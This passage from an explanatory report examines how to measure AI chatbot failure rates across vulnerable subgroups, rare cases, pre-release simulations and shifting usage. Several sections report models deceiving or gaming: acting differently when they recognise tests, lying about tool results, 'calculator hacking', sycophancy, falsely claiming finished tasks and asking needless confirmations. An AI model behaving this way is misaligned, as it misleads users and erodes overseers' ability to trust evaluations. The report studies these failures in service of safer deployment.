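Groups also differ in how they use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure* reports that 25.0% of young women and girls use them for mental-health advice, a higher share than among young people overall. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* reports that US adults who use models for this purpose are more likely to be young, male and Black, and to have poorer mental health. A developer that estimated its users' vulnerability from one survey could be wrong about another age group.

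Another reason to report separate figures for teenagers is that some safeguards apply only to them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, the parent accounts received no alerts.

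According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take several hours, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. The testers answered that they had linked some of the accounts early enough. The report adds that alerts did arrive for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. If so, the failure rate of the alerts depends heavily on the age of the account. The average failure rate over all linked accounts could be low even if the alerts rarely worked in the first few days.

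Averages also hide the small group of people who use AI for very long stretches. OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and under 2% chat for more than three hours without stopping (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If 2% of teenagers did this every day, they would account for about a quarter of the total time teenagers spend on ChatGPT.

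Longer conversations seem to give some failures more time to develop. In most of the groups of conversations with reality distortion potential that Sharma and colleagues examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Conversations in one group, about persecution, typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Test conversations are usually shorter. *K-Bench* (2026) simulates people at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug misuse in conversations of up to 20 turns, and reports that current models can do remarkably well. This is good evidence for conversations of that length, but many of the worst conversations on Claude lasted longer.

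In 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult, longer conversations. In 2026, it reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also found that the danger sometimes becomes clear only across several conversations, each of which looks harmless alone. Reviewers who judge one conversation at a time would miss these failures.

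### Finding enough rare cases

If a model fails with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% limit:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers therefore need about 30,000 cases without a single failure. With one failure, they would need about 47,000. For a group that makes up only a small part of all messages, a random sample would have to be enormous:

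| Group's share of all messages | Random messages needed to find 30,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 60 million |
| 0.01% | 300 million |
| 0.001% | 3 billion |

The last row could be suicidal messages in a language that accounts for 2% of use. A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards work equally well in every language, or as well for people with little education as for everyone else, faces this problem in each subgroup.

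Even after finding 30,000 cases, people would need 2,500 hours to review them at five minutes each. An AI judge would be faster, but if it wrongly marked 1% of good replies as failures, it would report about 300 failures for a model that made none.

Such large samples are needed only when failures within the group are rare. In 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A few hundred conversations are enough to detect rates like these. But if 1 in 10,000 conversations involved psychosis or mania, cutting the rate from 80% to 2% would lower the overall average by only 7.8 failures per 100,000 conversations.

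### Oversampling

The obvious remedy is for developers to collect rare cases deliberately, by running a cheap classifier over a huge number of conversations and sending reviewers mainly the ones it flags. For a study of emotional conversations, Anthropic started from 4,459,238 randomly chosen Claude conversations. At the price Anthropic estimated for Clio, sorting 60 million conversations would cost about $29,000.

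Suppose 60 million messages include 30,000 from suicidal people, and a classifier detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 327,000 messages, of which only 27,000 would be from suicidal people. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. OpenAI describes this trade-off in its estimates and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer conversations.

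The missed cases are the bigger problem, because when a message's meaning is too obscure for the classifier to detect, the chatbot may miss it too. If replies fail 5% of the time in detected cases and 50% of the time in missed ones, the true failure rate is 9.5%, but reviewers who see only the detected cases would measure 5%. To discover the difference, they would have to search the unflagged messages, of which only about 1 in 20,000 is relevant.

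Simulating users avoids the search and puts no real person at risk. Transluce used 157 simulated users and about 650 conversations per model version. It worked with more than 30 clinical experts and used anonymised data on real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make the simulations more realistic. But more conversations with the same 157 simulated users can't show how a model treats kinds of people they don't represent. Transluce also designed many of them as difficult edge cases, so we can't simply use its percentages as the failure rate in a calculation for real users.

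How much to oversample depends on the purpose. For the most precise overall average from a fixed number of reviews, each group's sample should be proportional to:

share of use × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

In the example with a 9% failure rate for suicidal messages and 0.1% for the rest, 10,000 reviews should include 45 suicidal messages, which is nine times their share of use but far too few to learn much about them. A developer that wants to protect this group has to accept a less precise average or pay for more reviews.

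### Reporting the worst group

Developers could publish the failure rate for the worst-served group alongside the average. Readers could then see poor results for vulnerable people even when good results for programmers lower the average.

The worst group's failure rate is unreliable when groups are small. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in each of 20 groups, and reviewers check 100 cases in each. There is about an 81% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 3% or more by luck, and the apparent worst group may change with every test. Adding more groups makes this worse, while merging groups can hide a real problem. A developer that chooses the groups after seeing the results can therefore make its model look better. The worst group may also be unimportant, such as requests for limericks in a rare dialect.

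Committing in advance to a short list of important groups would avoid most of this. The three tiers McBain and colleagues propose are one such list. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI has also promised to include separate tests for users under 18 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

Existing tests can supply some of these figures. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scores 20 models on only the 610 conversations relevant to mental health in HealthBench, a general health test that AI companies often use. The best models were statistically tied. Even zero failures in 610 representative cases would show only that a model's failure rate was below about 0.5%.

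A single score for mental health can also hide differences between abilities. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to sources of help. An average of the two abilities would make chatbots look better at referring people than they are.

### Weighting by severity

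Another approach keeps a single number but counts serious failures more heavily:

weighted rate = sum over groups of share of use × failure rate × severity

Return to the chatbot with 4.5 failed replies to suicidal messages and about 100 other failures per 100,000 messages. The weight given to the first kind determines how much it matters:

| Severity of a failed reply to a suicidal message, relative to other failures | Its share of the weighted rate |
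|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

There is no agreed way to choose between these weights, and the choice can reverse a decision. Suppose an update doubles the failures on suicidal messages from 4.5 to 9 per 100,000 but cuts other failures from 100 to 80. The unweighted rate falls from 104.5 to 89. But if a failed reply to a suicidal message counts more than about 4.4 times as much as another failure, the weighted rate rises.

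A weighted rate also lets enough small improvements make up for additional deaths, a trade-off many people would reject whatever the weights. Aviation mostly avoids this problem by publishing fatal accidents separately from other accidents. AI developers could also publish a separate rate for each level of severity, as Sharma and colleagues do. Anyone who wanted a single number could then apply their own weights.

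For the charity, the most useful of these figures is the failure rate in crisis conversations, together with the number of cases behind it. The charity can also find such cases more easily than the developer can, because they are common on its service but rare on a general chatbot. If 30% of its conversations involve distress, 100,000 conversations would include 30,000 such cases. With the texters' consent, the charity could give the model the opening messages of past conversations and have experienced volunteers judge the replies before the model talks to anyone in distress. This wouldn't show how a long conversation with the model would develop, so the charity would also need simulated conversations.

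## Do failure rates estimated before release match those found afterwards?

Most pre-release tests can't show how often a model will fail in use, because developers choose prompts that are hard. OpenAI has come closer by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. For its ChatGPT models, the failure rates estimated this way were typically within a factor of 1.5 of those found after release. But some estimates were badly wrong, and for the one model with a formal comparison, they were no better overall than assuming the old model's rates would continue.

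### Tests made of hard prompts

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes one of its main safety tests as "deliberately created to be difficult" and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The test consists of examples from real conversations and was built around cases that existing models handled badly.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.4's results on such prompts and its failure rates in ordinary ChatGPT use.

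| Type of failure | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

The ratio of the hard-prompt rate to the rate in use varies about twentyfold from row to row, so a developer can't divide every hard-prompt result by the same number to get the rate in use. Graphic violence was three times as common as hate on hard prompts, but hate was almost three times as common as graphic violence in use. Two kinds of failure had a rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts but still occurred in use.

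Testing a new model on prompts that old models failed can also make it look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of requests the old model failed, the old model would fail nearly every time and the new one about 1% of the time, though they are equally reliable.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of examples from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, tests before release will underestimate its failure rate in real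 use.

### Benchmark prompts and real questions

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the LMSYS dataset. One measure of similarity counted shared words, giving more weight to unusual ones, and the other used embeddings. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (about 0.06).

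This shows that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which nobody designed them to do. It gives little indication of how far a failure rate would differ, because the questions in any narrow collection, such as one about baking, would resemble each other more than they resemble everything people ask. Kaur also points out that the real queries come from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

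On some other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that both benchmarks cover a narrow, partly redundant range of possible attacks. The result could also mean that these measures are too coarse to distinguish attacks from ordinary questions.

Kaur also makes a more general argument that needs no measure of distance. If a model has no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. That result places no limit on its failure rate in use, because the benchmark may contain almost none of the requests that cause failures, so the overlap condition may not be met.

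Even the 0.57% assumes the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variants of one template. If prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Benchmark results can also use the wrong unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, so between 4 and 20 of its 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive answers, so the rate per answer matters more to them, but the card doesn't give it.

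Benchmarks outside safety testing also differ from real questions. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions people had asked chatbots with about 3,100 from ClimaQA, a benchmark based on textbooks. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, compared with roughly 20% of the real ones. People more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark hardly covers. Reweighting the benchmark by topic wouldn't be enough, because even within atmospheric science, its main topic, its questions differed from real ones in what they asked for and in the form of answer they required.

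### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, start from real use instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. They choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
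3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers freeze the instructions for an AI grader, which then checks every reply for each known kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

This matches the use mix without defining strata or estimating weights, because a random sample of conversations already contains each use in roughly its real proportion. But it assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

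The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 kinds of failure it tracks, 11 are types of forbidden or harmful content and 9 are types of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers compared the forecast and actual rates of each kind for the last three models, which gives 60 comparisons. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the actual rates.

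### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table shows seven of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
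| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

Across the 60 comparisons, forecast and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are about a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough size right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

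Williams and colleagues also formally compared the forecasts, scoring each by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted. Deployment simulation did better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). One reason is that many rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rates were often already close. Deployment simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate changed by less.

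A developer can't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use deployment simulation only where it works best. But a forecast that simply repeats the old rates can never predict a change, and deployment simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. A developer might reasonably accept some extra error on other rates to get forecasts like that.

Deployment simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Hard prompts exist for only nine of the 20 kinds of failure. For changes of that size among those nine, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and hard prompts in 7 (54%).

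Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model scored 0.0% on the hard extremism prompts, and the researchers counted ties as wrong. Without extremism, deployment simulation would be right on 9 of 10 changes and hard prompts on 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and hard prompts 9 times.

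Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but these didn't significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or estimates based on hard prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat the hard-prompt estimates (p = 0.006), but the team then found an error in those estimates, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They say the corrected comparison should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

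The April forecasts are still fair evidence about the improved method, because nobody on the team had seen the outcomes. But they cover only one model, and the forecasts actually made before release were less successful.

### Why was one forecast 21 times too low?

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 11.0 to 35.2 per 100,000 replies, although the forecast implied that it would fall to 1.7.

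Deployment simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it when the researchers later simulated that model's release using GPT-5 conversations. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT during the whole period. Finding one fairly common behaviour doesn't show how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

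To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations after release. This lets them split the error into two parts:

forecast ÷ real rate = (simulated rate on old openings ÷ simulated rate on new openings) × (simulated rate on new openings ÷ real rate)

Both comparisons hold the model fixed. Comparing old and new openings under the same simulation measures the effect of changed conversations, and comparing simulated and real replies from the same period measures the effect of an unrealistic simulation.

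The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so an unrealistic simulation must have caused at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking consists of misusing a tool, so small differences in how the software presented that tool could plausibly have had a large effect.

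Changes in what people asked probably mattered less because GPT-5.4 came out only about three months after GPT-5.2, in the same product, so many people were presumably asking for much the same things. The simulation's software affected every reply. This is encouraging, because a developer can fix that software but can't control what people ask. Using only the most recent conversations might also reduce the remaining error, since failure rates changed while each model was in use.

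The two parts of the split can cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were small. The old openings also contain the old model's replies, and the conversation might have gone differently if the new model had answered from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but it could matter more for a service like the charity's, where a long conversation may gradually go wrong.

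### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and developers can't safely let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. It might leak data or damage files, which are some of the failures they want to predict. In tests based on about 120,000 of their colleagues' tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Williams et al. therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses.

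To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed an AI judge a real and a simulated version of the same task. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

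GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates on these tasks were also similar to its real ones, so the simulation can reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use. The paper also gives predictions for GPT-5.5 as an agent but doesn't compare them with what happened later, so it doesn't show whether the simulation can forecast an agent's behaviour before release. OpenAI has kept using the approach, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

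### Forecasts from an old public dataset

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use public ones from the WildChat dataset, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. They compared the failure rates in these replies with those found in ChatGPT after each model's release.

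Failure rates estimated from public conversations two or three years old were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. This is unusually direct evidence of how well estimates carry over from one mix of uses to another, because the models and the grader were the same and mainly the conversations differed. The average error was about 40% larger with the older conversations, a surprisingly small increase given how much AI use has changed.

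Still, a 2.44-fold error is too large for many decisions. Estimates from WildChat can help tell a common failure from a rare one, but they often can't show which of two similar models fails less. For a given kind of failure, they identified the better model 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a broader version of the test, with five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could therefore mean a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

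For six kinds of failure that mostly concern agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the test had no more than two user messages, so they have little in common with long tasks that involve tools. WildChat is therefore a poor basis for an outside researcher to estimate how often an agent will fail.

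Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can show whether the model had identified a statement as false. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in estimated rates of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning had the largest effect on detecting concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

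Rankings of models may carry over from one test to another better than failure rates do. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both. That is remarkable for such different prompts, but Sheahan and Carroll note that it may only be because both tests mostly detect ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

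### What the forecasts leave out

The main study covers only part of ChatGPT's use. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes the API, which the charity would use. Even a perfect forecast of ChatGPT's failure rate could therefore be wrong for the charity's service.

Grading errors are easy to miss because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate after release. If it overlooks half of all harmful replies, both figures will be half the true rate and will still match. A successful forecast is evidence that the rate carried over from simulation to use, but people still have to check the grader separately. Detecting the misaligned behaviours also depends on the grader reading the model's reasoning, so it could become harder if future models hide their intentions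 or reason less clearly.

Old conversations can't show how people will use a model's new ability. If a model becomes able to book medical appointments, hardly any of the replayed conversations will contain a request to book one. Williams and colleagues caution that their results cover a series of fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

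Tests before release can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding rare behaviour, adds that released models face more varied inputs than testers give them.

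For these reasons, OpenAI uses deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, according to its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). Hard prompts remain useful because they can reveal that a model is capable of a failure that a random sample would probably miss.

### Estimating very rare failures

Asking a question only a few times can miss occasional failures, as Broadwater argued. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer.

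Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, and still too few for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues therefore alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average over sampled answers of harm × (answer's probability under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered model)

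Harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The method is importance weighting again, applied to answers instead of conversations. Suppose 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate is then 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones. In tests, the method matched the results of direct sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers.

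*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare failures occur without altering the model. The method pauses while many answers are partly written and groups them by how likely each seems to end in the failure. It then copies unfinished answers in the sparse groups, which include those that seem likely to fail, and drops some from the crowded groups. Each answer carries a weight, and the method adjusts the weights to keep each group's total unchanged, so the copying doesn't bias the estimate. By comparison, direct sampling takes about a million answers to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000.

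These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, and that rate can change enormously with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance, roughly 200,000 times higher, when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

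That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but the worst ones can account for most of the average failure rate. If people used all 25 equally often and the other 24 never caused harm, the average would still be about 0.8%. A developer that measured only the original wording would have a precise estimate for that wording alone. To estimate the failure rate in use, it would need to measure many wordings and know how often people use each.

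Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable. But both groups came from the same questions and the same rewording model, so the result doesn't show that the predictions would hold for the wordings real users choose.

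## How does the mix of uses change after release?

GPT-5.4 came out about three months after GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's forecasts didn't have to allow for much change in what people asked. Over two years, this kind of change, called drift, can alter a model's average failure rate even if the model stays the same.

The best public record of these changes is version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals data, which draws on a million ChatGPT messages a month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all 24 of its files. The table combines the shares of four topics with invented failure rates, which stay fixed throughout.

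| Topic | Share, July 2024 | Share, September 2026 | Invented failures per 10,000 | Contribution, July 2024 | Contribution, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | 2 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | 10 | 2.61 | 2.81 |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% | 4 | 0.97 | 1.48 |
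| All | 100% | 100% | – | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The average failure rate rises by about 16% with no change in the model. Practical guidance has the highest failure rate, but its share of use grew by only 2 points. Most of the rise comes from a shift in use from writing and technical help, which rarely fail in this example, to media and everything else.

The share of messages related to work also fell, from 51.6% to 32.2%. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer messages. If people sent more than 1.6 times as many messages in total in September 2026 as in July 2024, they also sent more writing requests.

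### Known uses grow and shrink

Sometimes a new feature changes the mix. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media use reached 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, after the company released a new image model in April 2026.

The mix can also change within a category. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of Americans' ChatGPT use at work in a year, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026). An analyst who treated work as one stratum would miss this shift.

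Other changes are seasonal. In its panel of US ChatGPT users, Rutgers University found that questions about schoolwork rise in late August, dip at Thanksgiving, fall by half over the winter break and fall again in summer. Questions about sports and politics rise and fall with big games and the news, respectively.

Seasonal changes in use can look like trends. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) attributes some of the drop to winter breaks in some countries. The Signals comparison has a similar weakness, because schools in much of the world are closed in July and open in September. Tutoring counts as practical guidance, so the new school year could explain much of that topic's 2-point rise. It can't easily explain the fall in writing, since students should need more help with writing in September than in July.

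The mix of uses also changes over shorter periods. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If a model failed in 10 of every 10,000 personal conversations and 2 of every 10,000 others, its overall failure rate would rise from 4.8 per 10,000 on weekdays to almost 6 at weekends. Anthropic used to take a single seven-day sample for each report, but now samples every day.

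### New kinds of user

ChatGPT's users have become older and more international. People aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. In France and Czechia, the share from people aged 35 and over grew by more than 10 percentage points in a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

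New users can arrive quickly. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026), from the polling firm Edison Research at SSRS, reports that 52% of US adults used chatbots weekly in February and 65% did three months later. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though the wording of the question changed.

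New users may have a different failure rate even on familiar tasks. Anthropic had Claude judge whether conversations succeeded, and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and 4 after further adjustment for model, country and type of use. With a 4-point gap, an increase in newcomers from 30% to 50% of use would lower the average success rate by 0.8 points, even if the model and the tasks stayed the same.

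People may be learning to use Claude better, or those who got poor results may have left. Anthropic can't tell which, because it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using it. Either way, a developer that adjusted only for task would miss most of the difference between new and long-time users.

Existing users also change their habits. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less striking because it includes every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't fall.

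### A use that the tests didn't cover

A use is harder to deal with when nobody knows its failure rate. One well-documented case is people using ChatGPT for emotional support and deeply personal advice.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The results of OpenAI's tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and began withdrawing it three days later.

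OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes personal advice as a use "we didn't see as much even a year ago". Before a release, OpenAI tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release checks. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

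When GPT-5 came out that August, OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. In October, it published its first estimates of how often conversations involved such distress. At the same time, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the first results. The August version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable answers to 50.7% of the prompts on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those on mental health. The version released on 3 October scored 97.6% and 92.6%. These scores don't represent average use, but the August version was the default for about seven weeks, and the mental-health test didn't exist during that time.

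A standard test came about six months after the faulty update, and the use had already been growing by then. OpenAI could have noticed this use before the update went wrong by looking for new uses in its records.

### From conversations to agents

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that most use of Claude had been conversation a year earlier. Since then, it said, sessions had increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out as an agent, and chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used it. OpenAI has made a similar move. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a model for ChatGPT Work and Codex that can operate a computer.

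Agents give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. The median ordinary conversation in which Claude writes a blog post has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. On Anthropic's autonomy scale from 1 to 5, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary conversations. About a third of that gap comes from a different mix of outputs, and the rest comes from people delegating more for the same types of output. Adjusting a chatbot's failure rate for the types of output would therefore leave out most of the change in autonomy.

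People may not read everything an agent produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all their agents' output. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but the same problem will arise wherever one person runs several agents.

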